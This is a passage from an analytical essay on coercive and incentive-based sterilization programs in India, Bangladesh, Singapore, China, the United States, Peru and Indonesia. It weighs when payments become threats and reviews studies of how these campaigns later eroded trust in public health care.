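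Historians disagree about whether India's program was already coercive at this stage. Prakash, following the historian Marika Vicziany, argues that it was, because people accepted the operation for money and not out of free will. But people do most jobs for money, and that alone doesn't make the jobs coercive. A better argument is that the state owed food to a starving family in Bihar. By Wertheimer's test, cash for an operation would have been an offer if the family also received adequate relief, but cash in place of relief was close to a threat.

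### The Emergency, 1975 to 1977

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. She declared a state of emergency, censored the press and jailed opponents without trial. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made family planning one of his personal campaigns and pressed the states' chief ministers for results.

In April 1976, India's health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new policy in *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*. He declined to make sterilization compulsory nationwide "at least for the time being" because many areas lacked the doctors and administrators. States could pass such laws, and he advised those that did to set the limit at three children. States could also favor people who had accepted family planning when allotting houses and loans. The payment to sterilization patients became 150 rupees for people with two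 children or fewer, 100 for those with three and 70 for those with more. Singh also promised group incentives to doctors, teachers, cooperatives and local councils.

Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilization bill that August, but the president of India never gave his assent. No law requiring the operation therefore took effect. The campaign worked through conditions on jobs and services, along with physical force in some places. Those conditions applied at every level of government:

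| Who faced the condition | What they had to deliver | What they stood to lose or gain |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | Good results in family planning | 8% of central aid to the states depended on it |
| Chief ministers | Sterilizations at or above the target | In some cases, their position |
| Health workers, teachers, other public employees | A quota of recruits, and often their own sterilization | Salary, promotion or job |
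| Recruiters | Patients | A fee for each one |
| Ordinary citizens | A sterilization certificate | Free medical care, rations, housing plots, electricity or water |

In *For Reasons of State* (1977), excerpted on Scroll.in, the journalists John Dayal and Ajoy Bose report that in June 1976 Delhi began charging for hospital treatment that had been free, at 5 rupees a day for outpatients and 10 for inpatients. Patients had to show a ration card listing their family. Those with more than two children could have free treatment only if they or their spouse produced a sterilization certificate. The city's health department had a quota of 1,300 sterilizations for the last two weeks of April alone, and employees who fell short received no salary.

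Staff at one hospital set up a recruiting table by the car park. That August they told a widower over 55, who had a fever, that he could not join the queue for medicine until he signed up for a vasectomy. His wife had died in the same hospital five days earlier. A senior doctor noticed him crying and sent the recruiters away. The operation would have counted toward the quota even though it would have prevented no births.

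Employees could usually meet their quota by "motivating" somebody else to be sterilized, so middlemen soon began obtaining sterilization certificates, sometimes by force, and selling them. Sreenivas draws on the anthropologist Emma Tarlo, who studied a Delhi neighborhood where a schoolteacher threatened to fail pupils whose parents did not hand over a certificate. Housing officials there demanded one before they would give land to people whose homes the government had demolished. Tarlo observed that everybody was under pressure in theory, but that the pressure "accumulated downwards". A clerk could buy a certificate, but a man with no money and nobody to recruit could meet the demand only by being sterilized himself.

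India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists targets and results for every state. Officials recorded 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76 against a target of 2.5 million, and 8.1 million in 1976–77 against a target of 4.3 million. Madhya Pradesh reached nearly four times its target, Haryana more than four times and Delhi almost five. Kerala, where the large voluntary camps had begun, fell slightly short. An official inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah later received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Pelras and Renk, who used the inquiry's papers, also count 9,566 complaints of compulsion and about 110,000 reports that officials had sterilized people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children.

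Nobody knows what share of the 8.1 million people reported as sterilized were coerced. Some wanted the operation, and officials with quotas had reason to inflate the figures. But sterilizations tripled in a year, and, as Gulhati also concluded in 1977, new information campaigns or somewhat higher payments could hardly have worked so fast.

The payment changed little, from 114 rupees at the second Ernakulam camp to between 70 and 150 under the 1976 policy, but the consequences of refusing became much more severe. In 1971, a man who stayed away from the camp missed only the payment. Five years later, he might also lose free treatment, his rations or the plot that was to replace his demolished home. Because officials were now withholding things that people already had or were entitled to, the offer had become a threat.

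Gulhati remarked that the distinction between conditions and coercion "tended to become academic" because the Indian government was employer, lender, landlord and issuer of ration cards to its citizens. Courts offered little protection. A government that also supplied most people's income would have more power over them than India's did.

Voters punished Indira Gandhi's Congress party in the election of March 1977. It lost, and did worst in the states where the sterilization campaign had been harshest, but it returned to power three years later.

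### Targets after the Emergency

The new government rejected compulsion and renamed the program "family welfare", but kept its targets and payments. Sreenivas argues that the Shah inquiry made this easier by treating the program as voluntary before 1975 and the Emergency as an aberration. Blame fell on vasectomy, and the share of sterilization patients who were men dropped from three-quarters in 1976–77 to less than 20% the following year. Central targets lasted until 1996, and some states and districts continued to set their own after that.

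In November 2014 a surgeon at a government camp in Chhattisgarh, India, sterilized 83 women in a few hours, although official guidelines allowed 30 operations a day. About 15 women died after that camp and others held the same week. The state blamed contaminated drugs, while others suspected infection from poor hygiene. A team from four Indian health organizations investigated and, the Deccan Herald reported, called on the state to publish the post-mortem and drug test results. One of the four, the Family Planning Association of India, had worked closely with the government during the Emergency. At the launch of the team's report, Poonam Muttreja of the Population Foundation of India complained that India had still not given up targets and incentives.

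The women in Chhattisgarh had agreed to the operation, and no evidence suggests that officials forced them. Their deaths point to a danger other than force, because a program that counts operations rewards speed, and patients who come for a small payment have little power to insist on better care. In 2020, Madhya Pradesh issued an order that allowed health workers' pay to be suspended if they failed to recruit enough men for vasectomy. The state withdrew it after critics compared it with what happened in 1976.

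### Bangladesh in the 1980s

Bangladesh's government always described sterilization as voluntary and never declared a state of emergency to reduce births. In 1983 the country's main foreign funders, including the World Bank and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), circulated a paper in Dhaka that called for larger sterilization incentives and a "drastic" cut in population growth. The government then raised its sterilization payments and began to penalize family planning workers who missed monthly quotas.

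Under the revised scheme, a man or woman who had the operation received 175 taka, worth several weeks' wages, and a free sari or sarong. Clinic staff earned a fee for each operation, and government health workers, village midwives and members of the public could earn one for each patient they brought in. USAID paid 85% of the incentives and referral fees until 1988, even though Congress had banned using American funds for such incentives. The agency said that the cash compensated patients for travel, food and lost wages, and that the clothing was "surgical apparel".

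Hartmann and Standing (1985) made the most serious allegation in *Food, saris and sterilization*, a pamphlet whose back cover described women's choice as "sterilize or starve". In *Population Patrol* (1991), Hartmann describes Rohima, a 20-year-old whose husband had divorced her while she was pregnant. She husked rice for a wealthy family until the floods of 1984 ended the work. Her four-month-old son was living on barley water when she asked an official for food. He told her she could have wheat if she agreed to sterilization. She agreed, which made it unlikely that she would ever remarry.

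Field workers from British charities found other women whom officials had denied United Nations food aid in the same way. The World Bank described these as isolated cases of "over-zealous local officials". That may be right, in that no national rule authorized the practice. But each official had a quota to meet and a supply of wheat that hungry people needed, so officials could commit this abuse without an order from above.

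Recruiting agents, who brought in almost half of the men who had vasectomies, caused other abuses. In 1987 an agent stopped Osman Ali, an 80-year-old peasant, on his way home and promised him a sarong and 175 taka. Ali's only wife was past menopause, so the agent told him to claim two wives, aged 36 and 22. After the vasectomy, the agent collected his fee and stole Ali's money and sarong. Ali had a stroke and died the next day.

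Sweden withdrew from the World Bank's population project in protest at the incentives. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway stayed on condition that the Bank commission a study, which John Cleland and W. Parker Mauldin completed in 1987. They found that the payment acted as an incentive in "a substantial minority of cases", especially for men, the very poor and people in an economic crisis. They still recommended keeping it because it helped poor people meet the costs of an operation. They thought the cash mostly prompted couples who already wanted no more children to have the operation, and that this raised no serious ethical problem.

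Hardee, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving the Goal of the London Summit on Family Planning*, also defended the payments to patients. They cited research that found these payments did not influence patients' decisions and so were not coercive, but they agreed that fees for recruiters and clinic staff caused problems. They counted Hartmann and Standing among activists who opposed family planning. The two replied in a 2016 letter, *Coercive Sterilization*, that their pamphlet had explicitly supported voluntary programs. Hardee and colleagues regretted the wording and granted that there had been "grounds for concern about coercion" at the time, particularly over payments to providers. They added that USAID had paid for monitoring to make sure patients were willing.

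The two sides were largely describing different people. A payment of 175 taka toward the cost was harmless for a couple who wanted no more children, but it could decide whether a landless laborer was sterilized in the lean months before the rice harvest, when sterilizations rose every year. An average over all patients would hide the effect on such laborers, and Cleland and Mauldin's "substantial minority" is hard to reconcile with the claim that payments had no influence. By the time Hartmann wrote in 1991, the government had abolished referral fees but still paid patients.

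### Singapore, the United States and China

Singapore's rules explicitly treated parents differently by class. In the 1970s the government charged higher hospital fees for each successive birth and gave the children of large families lower priority for school places. In 1984 it began to target parents by education, because Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew worried that graduates were having too few children. It offered S$10,000 to women under 30 who agreed to sterilization after their first or second child. The grant was limited to couples with little schooling and a combined income of no more than S$1,500 a month, and was paid into a savings account from which they could buy a public flat. A woman who had another child had to repay it with interest. That year the government also gave priority in school admission to the children of graduate mothers with three or more children.

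Public anger ended the privilege for graduates within about a year. By 1987 the government was encouraging couples to have three or more children if they could afford it, but it still offered housing and education grants to low-income couples who stopped at two. The S$10,000 was more than six months' income for an eligible couple. But no recruiter earned a fee for each patient, and a woman who declined lost nothing she already had.

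The "family cap" in American welfare denied families the usual benefit increase for a new child if the mother was already receiving aid when she conceived. New Jersey passed the first cap in 1992, and more than 20 states followed. In New Jersey, a mother with one child received up to $322 a month, and a second child would have raised that to $424. Under the cap, the maximum stayed at $322, which cut the amount per person from $161 to about $107.

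A 2001 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that caps reduced payments to about 108,000 families in an average month of 2000. The office could not determine whether the caps had lowered the number of births. A cap reduced support for the baby even if it had not influenced the mother. California exempted children conceived despite sterilization, an IUD or a contraceptive implant, but not despite the pill or condoms. To claim the exemption, the mother had to tell the welfare office about her contraception. California repealed its cap in 2016 and New Jersey in 2020, though several other states kept theirs.

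China applied its limits to nearly everyone. Between 1980 and 2015 most urban couples could have only one child, while many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl. Hardee and colleagues describe how officials tracked women's menstrual periods and often posted the information in public. If one couple broke the rule, their whole work unit lost its rewards. Local officials' bonuses and promotion depended on meeting birth quotas. Couples with an unauthorized child paid a fine that could amount to several years' income. Rich couples could pay it, but officials often refused to register the children of couples who could not. In 2015 about 13 million people in China had no registration, many of them for this reason, which made it hard for them to attend school, see a doctor or take a legal job.

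China raised the limit to two children in 2016 and to three in 2021, when it also abolished the fines. In July 2025 it announced a childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each first, second or third child under three. The total of 10,800 yuan per child is far less than many couples once paid in fines. Within a single generation, China has gone from fining couples for having a second child to paying them for it, too late for those whom officials pressed into sterilization in the 1990s.

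### Quotas, unrelated benefits and the poor

| Program | Quotas for those who enforced it | What people received or lost | Who could hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1976–77 | Yes, backed by salaries and jobs | Medical care, rations, housing, schooling | People who could not buy a certificate or pay fees |
| Bangladesh, 1980s | Yes, monthly | Cash and clothing; in some places, food aid | The landless, especially before harvest |
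| Singapore, 1984 | No | A grant toward a flat | Nobody, though only low-income couples could apply |
| American family caps | No | Welfare for the new child | Families on welfare |
| China, 1980–2015 | Yes, backed by bonuses and promotion | Fines, registration, a work unit's rewards | People who could not pay the fine |

The worst abuses occurred where officials had quotas. In Peru, for example, between 200,000 and 300,000 women were sterilized under President Alberto Fujimori in the late 1990s, many of them poor and indigenous. Health workers confirmed that they had government targets and could lose their jobs for missing them. About 2,000 women reported that they had been forced to have the procedure.

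Quotas do not always lead to coercion. In Rwanda, district mayors sign yearly performance contracts with the president that include targets for contraceptive use. Hardee and colleagues found no reports of coercion there, although some observers worry about community pressure. The researchers classify targets and incentives as "red flags" that need monitoring, and birth limits and compulsory contraception as outright violations. The consequences for an official who misses a target probably matter, because a poor review gives a mayor a reason to improve the clinic, while the threat of losing this month's salary pushes a nurse to find a patient within days.

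Officials also tended to attach the condition to whatever people needed most, such as hospital treatment for a fever or wheat after a flood. These have no connection with family size, but a sick or hungry person will give up a great deal for them. Such conditions also turn staff who ought to be helping people into enforcers. In India, the damage outlasted the campaign. Pelras and Renk found that parents in the hardest-hit states had fewer of their later children vaccinated.

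Even rules that applied to everyone mostly constrained the poor, as expected from the earlier worked example. Better-off people in Delhi could pay 5 rupees to see a doctor, and rich couples in China could pay the fine. Singapore and American welfare programs openly targeted the poor. Some governments have singled out other groups. In 2013, Myanmar imposed a birth limit only on Rohingya Muslims in two townships.

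### West Java and Assam

On April 28, 2025, Dedi Mulyadi, the governor of West Java, proposed a condition much like Delhi's. Husbands in poor families would need a vasectomy before the family could receive provincial aid. West Java is Indonesia's most populous province, with about 50 million people. The aid included scholarships, food, public housing and new electricity connections, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian province dangles cash for men to get vasectomy* (2025). Mulyadi argued that poor families generally have many children and that men should share responsibility for birth control. Officials would check applicants against family planning records, and people who had not taken part in family planning "should first adopt birth control measures", he said, according to Indonesia's state news agency, ANTARA (2025).

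Two national officials responded within a week. Muhaimin Iskandar, the coordinating minister for community empowerment, said that regional governments "cannot make their own rules" about who receives social assistance, and that the national government had never required family planning. Atnike Nova Sigiro, the head of the national human rights commission, said that decisions about one's body are human rights and that no government should exchange them for aid, ANTARA reported. Sigiro's argument would apply to any government, but the minister's depends on who has the authority to set the rule, so it would fail if a later national government wanted the same one.

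Wisnu Setiadi Nugroho, an economist quoted by Universitas Gadjah Mada, predicted fake vasectomy certificates and unlicensed clinics, which fits what happened in Delhi. He recommended reviving Indonesia's Suharto-era family planning program, which he said had lowered birth rates without coercion. Others have disputed that the program was free of coercion. Hardee and colleagues describe village heads who visited reluctant couples at home, although one detailed study concluded that actual coercion was very rare.

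By June the province had replaced the condition with a payment. Men aged 35 or over with at least two children could receive 500,000 rupiah, about $30, for a vasectomy if they were healthy and their wives agreed. More than 200 came forward in one district, which could afford only 60 operations. The provincial poverty line was 535,000 rupiah per person per month, so the payment would support a family of four at that level for about a week. Officials in India had moved in the opposite direction, from payments to withholding aid. Rahmat Syafei, chairman of the province's council of Islamic leaders, said that vasectomy could be an incentive but not a prerequisite for aid.

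The payment is still connected to welfare, because part of the money comes from the province's social assistance fund. One of the first 60 patients, an electrician with six children, told The Straits Times that he would welcome "any further social aid linked to my vasectomy". If the province gave men who had vasectomies priority for other aid, it would in effect restore the governor's original condition.

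The Indian state of Assam ties a benefit to family size. In January 2024 its chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, announced a grant to help rural women in self-help groups, which are small savings and credit associations, start businesses. The grant began at 10,000 rupees, about $120, with more to follow for women who used it well. To qualify, women from most communities could have no more than three children, while those from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special legal protection, could have up to four. Recipients also had to enroll any school-age daughters in school. Sarma argued that a woman with four children would have no time to run a business.

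That reason connects the condition with the benefit, whereas Delhi's officials could not have made such a connection for fever treatment. But it does not explain why a tribal woman with four children would have more time than a Muslim woman with four. Critics suspected that the rule was aimed at Bengali-speaking Muslims, whose families are larger on average. In the national health survey of 2019–21, Muslim women in Assam had about 2.4 children each and Hindu women about 1.6, so the average family in either group was within the limit.

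A woman who already has more children than the limit allows cannot comply, so for her the limit is an eligibility rule that penalizes decisions she made years before anyone announced it. The limit could influence a woman with three children who is still waiting for the later payments and wants a fourth, because if she has the child, she may lose money that a better-off woman would never have needed to apply for.

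## What recipients and later data say about consent, regret and trust

In interviews, most people who accepted money for sterilization have said that they wanted the operation. That is hard to reconcile with quotas, withheld wheat and traded certificates, unless the abuses affected a minority or the interviews missed the people who suffered them. There is some evidence for both explanations.

### What people say about paid sterilization

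Cleland and Mauldin surveyed sterilized people for their 1987 study of the program in Bangladesh. Most were satisfied, and few had gone to the clinic mainly for the money. But a quarter of those with fewer than three children regretted the operation.

A payment can tip a decision without being the main reason for it. Someone who already wanted no more children may go to the clinic sooner because of the payment, and will truthfully tell an interviewer that their family was complete. Timing matters much more to a couple with one or two small children, who may later want another child or lose one. Al and colleagues suggested treating unusually high regret as a warning that a choice was not really people's own. Regret by one in four is high for an operation that is usually permanent.

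*How and Why Women Choose Sterilization* (Landry, 1990) is more reassuring. It reports surveys from 1984 to 1986 in Bangladesh and five other countries, which found that women had made informed and voluntary decisions. Hartmann, the critic of the Bangladeshi program, observed that more prosperous couples there tended to choose the pill or the IUD, which are reversible. Both findings can be true, because Landry's respondents may well have known what they were agreeing to, but a survey of people who accepted sterilization cannot show why poorer couples so often ended up with it.

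Regret in India is lower. According to *Sterilization regret in India*, 6% of sterilized women reported it in the national health survey of 1992–93 and 7% in 2015–16. The rate dipped in between, then rose by 58% in the last decade of that period. Women who were paid seem to regret the operation less. *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India* (Bansal, Dwivedi and Shirisha, 2022) analyzed the 2015–16 answers of 194,207 women and found that those who had received compensation were 33% less likely to report regret. If 7 in 100 unpaid women regretted the operation, just under 5 in 100 paid women would.

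That result counts against the idea that payments lure large numbers of Indian women into operations they later regret, but it doesn't show that the money prevents regret. Government facilities pay most of their patients and private hospitals pay very few, so paid and unpaid women differ in income and in the care they received. A statistical model can adjust only for the differences the survey recorded.

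Regret is also an imperfect measure of consent, because people can regret a free choice or come to be glad of a smaller family they were pressured into. A man Emma Tarlo interviewed about the Emergency said officers had told him he could keep his job only if he had the operation. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agreed to it because I had to save my job". If an interviewer had asked him whether he consented, he might honestly have said yes.

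### Interviews in Jharkhand

Longer interviews can reveal more about people's reasons. For *Role of financial incentives in family planning services in India* (2021), Lalchandani, Gupta and colleagues interviewed 64 people in late 2018 in two districts of Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Twenty were clients who had recently been sterilized or had an IUD fitted. The others were village recruiters, nurses, doctors, officials and staff of aid organizations. The government paid clients between 1,100 and 3,000 rupees (about $15 to $41) for a sterilization, depending on the procedure and the district, but only 300 rupees for an IUD fitted after childbirth.

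All 20 clients said they would have done the same without the money. Most wanted no more children or a longer gap before the next one, and several men had chosen a vasectomy because they thought their wives were too weak for surgery. A couple of clients had not known about the payment until afterward. Those who received it spent it on nourishing food, medicine and travel, or used it to replace lost wages.

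Other interviewees were less sure. Most recruiters agreed that clients came because they wanted to, but most also expected fewer to come if the payments stopped, because some needed the money. Officials thought the payments mattered even more, especially for the poorest families. One official proposed stopping them in a few districts first to see what happened, which would test the payments' effect much better than any interview.

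The researchers' method of finding clients favored contented ones. They started with the recruiters and looked for people those recruiters had persuaded. A recruiter or nurse approached each client first and passed on the details of those willing to talk. A recruiter who had bullied someone into an operation would have been very unlikely to put that person's name forward. Jhpiego, the health organization that carried out the study, had also been advising the state's family planning program for more than ten years.

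The interviews are more convincing where people contradicted each other or spoke against their own interest. The recruiters, known as ASHAs, said they explained every method, but most clients said nobody had told them about the alternatives, and most could not describe the side effects of the method they were using. The clients still felt they had known enough to decide. ASHAs have no salary and depend on fees, which were 200 to 400 rupees for a sterilization and 150 for an IUD. Most ASHAs said openly that the fees mattered a great deal to them, and some officials and aid workers suspected that staff pushed the methods that paid. So paying recruiters may have influenced these decisions more than paying clients.

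### Consent that is uninformed, paid for or without alternatives

Woskie and Roseman (2025), in *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, argue that researchers should stop asking people whether coercion took place, because governments, clinics and patients all know what the acceptable answer is. They compare the problem with an American survey that asked hospitals whether they had electronic records. Nearly all said yes, because they had computers, and the answers changed only when researchers asked what the computers could do. For sterilization, Woskie and Roseman propose checking separately whether the patient had the basic facts, whether money or benefits depended on her agreeing, and whether she could have had another method.

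A patient's consent is uninformed if she agrees without the facts she needs. Woskie and Roseman cite an immigration detention center in the US state of Georgia, where more than a dozen women alleged that a doctor had removed their wombs without valid consent. One detainee said that staff told her she needed surgery for an ovarian cyst and gave her an electronic tablet to sign, with no explanation. Women in ordinary clinics often lack information too. In 29 countries with comparable surveys, only 28% of sterilized women said that a provider had told them about other methods of contraception, about side effects and about what to do if they had any. Women using other methods were more likely to have heard all three. This is also a low standard, because none of the three questions covers the most important fact, that the operation is permanent.

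Recruiters have sometimes lied about whether sterilization can be reversed. Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, quotes a survey of four Indian states during the Emergency, which found that health workers quietly told hesitant people that doctors could reverse the operation if they wanted another child. People who believed this agreed to something different from what they got, whether or not anyone paid or threatened them.

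Woskie and Roseman used India's latest national health survey, which included 188,569 sterilized women, to measure how often payment accompanies consent. Of these women, 55.7% had received money, on average about 3,100 rupees. The Indian government calls this compensation for the costs of the operation, but among women who received money at government facilities, between 27.5% (in sterilization camps) and 39.3% (in public hospitals) got more than they had spent.

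Woskie and Roseman put the share for all paid women at 46.8%, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown because nearly all the paid women went to government facilities. Weighting each type of facility by the number of women it paid gives about 36%, so roughly one in five sterilized women in India gained money. Some may also have lost wages while recovering, which would leave fewer with a real gain. Only about 4% had the operation in a camp, so the Indian Supreme Court's decision to close the camps did little to change payment.

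Woskie and Roseman's last category, constrained-market consent, covers people who know the facts and receive no money but have no other contraceptive method available. They measure this with an index that economists use for monopolies, which adds up the squares of each method's percentage share of users. If everyone used one method, the index would be 10,000. North Korea scores 9,040, because more than 95% of women using modern contraception there have an IUD. Woskie and Roseman acknowledge that the index cannot distinguish a country where women can get only IUDs from one where they prefer them.

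They count all three as coercion, following a definition that United Nations agencies adopted in 2014, which is much broader than Wertheimer's test. A clinic that never mentions the pill has failed its patient but has not threatened her, and a payment of 500 rupees above costs to a woman with a decent income is an ordinary offer. The broad definition helps find clinics that need attention, but it cannot identify the cases that matter most for a conditional income. To identify those, a survey would have to ask what the person would have lived on if she had refused, and none of the three measures covers that.

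One of their examples comes from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. In June 2020 a county government there directed officials to classify married women who had adopted long-term birth control as "trustworthy". People whom officials considered untrustworthy could be sent to an internment camp. A woman might have known what an IUD was and received no money for getting one, and still have had no real choice.

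### Conditions that staff add

The people who administer conditional cash programs can add to the written requirements. Tara Patricia Cookson followed poor mothers in rural Peru who received money from Juntos, the national conditional cash program, and *Unjust Conditions* describes the ordeals they went through to take part (Cookson, 2018). The mothers kept to the strict schedule of school attendance and health visits that the program's designers in Lima intended. They also obeyed many further instructions from Juntos staff and other local authorities, which Cookson calls "shadow conditions". Staff enforced these by threatening to suspend payments and accusing women of being irresponsible mothers.

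Nobody in Lima had approved the extra demands, and the mothers had not agreed to them when they joined. The mothers complied because the person giving the instruction could also report them for missing a clinic visit. Official rules are therefore a poor guide to what recipients do for their money. The randomized trials of cash tested the written condition, but if staff in some villages added demands, the results would include the effects of those demands too.

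In *The Ironic Conditions of Clinics and Schools*, a chapter of the same book, Cookson reports that clinics and schools had persistent staff shortages, poor teaching and inadequate buildings, and discriminated against the women who used them. The program monitored whether mothers turned up, but not whether the state had provided a nurse or a competent teacher. A mother could therefore lose money for missing a visit that would have been of little use to her or her child, while the clinic faced no penalty.

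The anthropologist Vania Smith-Oka did fieldwork on Oportunidades, the Mexican program that succeeded Progresa, in an Indigenous Nahua community in Veracruz. *Unintended Consequences* (2009) describes how clinic staff pressed women in the program to accept IUDs or sterilization, although neither was a condition of the payment. The same staff recorded the women's attendance, which could make their advice hard to refuse.

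A separate Mexican study, which Lalchandani and colleagues summarize, linked the cash program to greater use of modern contraception among adolescent and young adult women, though not to fewer teenage pregnancies. Regular clinic visits could have given young women access to contraception they wanted, or nurses could have pressed it on them. Statistics on contraceptive use alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. An ethnographer can do so in one community but cannot determine how common either is across a country.

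Similar pressure occurs in rich countries, sometimes as written policy. Boydell, Smith and Parray (2023) report in *Hidden in plain sight* that until the summer of 2021, some vulnerable women in the United Kingdom had to have a long-acting contraceptive, such as an implant or IUD, before they could get additional social support. They reviewed 92 papers on coercion and long-acting contraceptives and concluded that the targets were always disadvantaged or excluded groups. Because they set out to collect reports of coercion, their review cannot show how often clinics coerce patients. Sixty-one of the papers concerned the United States, which probably reflects where researchers have looked.

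### Vaccination, health care and violence after India's Emergency

Interviews cover only people who can be found and are willing to talk. Economists have instead compared places where a campaign was harsh with places where it was milder, before and after the campaign. If the harsh places changed more, and nothing else explains it, they attribute the difference to the campaign. They assume that an unusually high number of operations is a sign of force, and their method cannot show whether any particular person consented.

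For India that assumption is reasonable. Pelras and Renk measured each state's excess as the number of sterilizations above its official target for 1976–77, as a share of that target. The half of the states with the larger excess accounted for 82% of the complaints about family planning that reached the Shah inquiry and 88% of the reported sterilizations of unmarried people. They had more than four times as many complaints per person as the other half.

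Pelras and Renk then used a 1982 survey of rural families to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. If a state had performed twice its target number of sterilizations, children born afterward were 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine (against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) than if it had only met the target, and 17% less likely to have had any vaccine. Pelras and Renk estimate that a 34% decline would mean about six million fewer children with the triple vaccine.

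The larger percentage is less certain. Only about a fifth of the children had received the triple vaccine, so a fall of 7 percentage points is large in relative terms. If the campaign had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of that size about 6% of the time in the village comparison and 22% of the time in the comparison of siblings. The share of children who had received any vaccine fell by about 14 points from an average of 75%, and chance would produce a fall that large only about 1% of the time. However, the younger children had had less time to get vaccinated, which would bias this result if families in the hardest-hit states had always vaccinated later. Pelras and Renk could not check whether they had.

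They attribute the decline to lost trust, mostly by ruling out other explanations. The number of clinics and health workers did not fall more in the hardest-hit states. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so they had not become less careful about their children's health. Better-educated parents, who were more likely to have read about the abuses, also vaccinated less in those states than similar parents elsewhere. All of this fits a loss of trust, but the survey had no question about whether parents trusted the clinic.

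Distrust may have lasted for decades. Sur studied why so many Indian households pay private practitioners, most without formal medical qualifications, when qualified doctors offer free care in public hospitals. He found that an average excess of sterilizations in 1976–77 lowered the use of public health care in 2015–16 by 18.6 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 44.2%. Households in the affected states also reported less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones. According to Pelras and Renk, Sur also found lower vaccination rates there today.

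Some states may always have been different, so Sur used each state capital's distance from New Delhi to predict how harsh the campaign was there. Distance predicts harshness because Sanjay Gandhi pushed the campaign hardest in the north. But it could also reflect other differences between northern and southern India that affect health care. Sur checked several, including earlier sterilization rates, population growth and income, and found no link. With so few states to compare, an unmeasured difference could still explain part of a very large effect.

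In the newest study, Singh and Vincent examined consequences outside health care by comparing crime in districts with above-average and below-average growth in sterilization during the Emergency. In the typical district, the share of couples sterilized in a year more than quadrupled. After 1976, murders rose by 17% more and recorded rapes by 33% more in the harder-hit districts, while property crime showed no comparable rise. The differences lasted about thirty years. Men in those districts were less satisfied with their lives, and people were more accepting of violence against wives. Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and that some of them passed on their anger or attitudes, since most of the later offenders were too young to have been its targets.

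The murder figures deserve more weight than the rape figures, because police rarely miss a murder, whereas a rise in recorded rapes may mean that more women reported them. The explanation is more speculative than the figures. Crime records begin in 1972, which leaves only four years to check whether crime trends in the two groups of districts already differed, and about 160 districts had too many gaps in their records to include.

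These three Indian studies agree, but they are not independent. All measure the campaign with government sterilization figures from the same period, which officials had reason to inflate, and two of the studies come from researchers who developed one of the measures together. If the north was changing in some way that the data don't show, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Two of the studies tested whether the campaign had lowered fertility as intended, and neither found that it had. Birth rates fell no faster in states that had performed more sterilizations, and Singh and Vincent found no decline in fertility in the harder-hit districts. They found a small rise among families that had no son before the Emergency, though it did not appear in every version of the analysis. One likely reason is that the use of all types of contraception fell after 1977, when family planning had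 become a political liability.

### Peru after the sterilizations became public

Peru offers a better test of what people do when they learn about coercion, because Alberto Fujimori's government controlled much of the press during the campaign. Most Peruvians heard about the abuses only after 2001, when a new government began to investigate. Leon-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán (2022), in *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services*, compared municipalities with more and fewer registered victims before and after 2001.

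After the disclosure, women in the more affected municipalities used less contraception and less care in pregnancy and childbirth. They were also less likely to take a sick child to a public clinic, and although some went to private clinics instead, fewer sick children received any care. For every 10% more registered cases, use of pregnancy and delivery care was 4.1% lower and an index of child health was 4.5% worse. The effects were still present in 2017. They were as strong among women who had been too young for the campaign, so people did not have to experience the abuse to react to it.

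Trust fell mainly in places where Fujimori's party had been popular. People there lost confidence in the government, the public administration and the courts, but not in other institutions, apparently because they felt let down by a government they had believed in. This suggests that a conditional payment program can look well accepted for years simply because its recipients don't know how it treats others.

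The registry that Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues relied on records women's own accounts. Peru's Ministry of Justice created it in 2015, and by August 2021 it included 6,794 of the perhaps 300,000 women whom the campaign sterilized. Doctors examined each woman, and officials checked her medical records where they existed. These checks established that she had been sterilized, but not whether she had agreed to it. Some women may have joined in the hope of compensation, while many others probably never heard of the registry or did not want to reopen the matter. The registry is therefore more useful for showing where complaints were common than for counting victims.

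The registered women were much more likely to speak Quechua, an Indigenous language, than the sterilized women in Peru's national health surveys (48% versus 10%), though the difference may partly reflect how interviewers asked about language. According to an article in N-IUSSP, an online magazine for demographers, Indigenous women were less inclined than other women to choose sterilization both before and after the campaign. Their choices when nobody was pressing them are some evidence of what they wanted, and support the women who say they did not want to be sterilized.

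| Study | What it compares | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelras and Renk | Children born before and after April 1976, in states with more and fewer excess sterilizations | About 9,500 rural children in 16 states | Survey in 1982 |
| Sur | Households in states with more and fewer excess sterilizations | National health survey | 2015–16 |
| Singh and Vincent | Districts with a larger and a smaller rise in sterilization | 199 districts | 1972–2013 |
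| Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues | Municipalities with more and fewer registered victims, before and after 2001 | 329,630 women | 1991–2017 |

### A payment without force

All four studies concern campaigns that used threats or deceit on a large scale, so they cannot show what payment alone does. The best evidence on this comes from Devi Rupak, a scheme in the Indian state of Haryana that paid couples who stopped at one child or at two daughters. It paid considerably more to parents of a single girl than to parents of a single boy, because the state also wanted to reduce the shortage of girls. The economist S. Anukriti found in *Financial Incentives and the Fertility-Sex Ratio Trade-Off* (2018) that fertility fell but the proportion of boys among newborns rose, because many families would not give up having a son even for the larger payment.

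Couples who already had a son could stop having children and collect the payment, while some who wanted both the payment and a son apparently used sex-selective abortion. Nobody threatened them, and by most accounts of coercion their consent was valid. The harm fell on girls and on a state that already had too few of them. Interviews with satisfied recipients would have missed this harm, because each couple could be content with its own decision even though nobody had chosen the combined effect.

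### Why surveys and later data disagree

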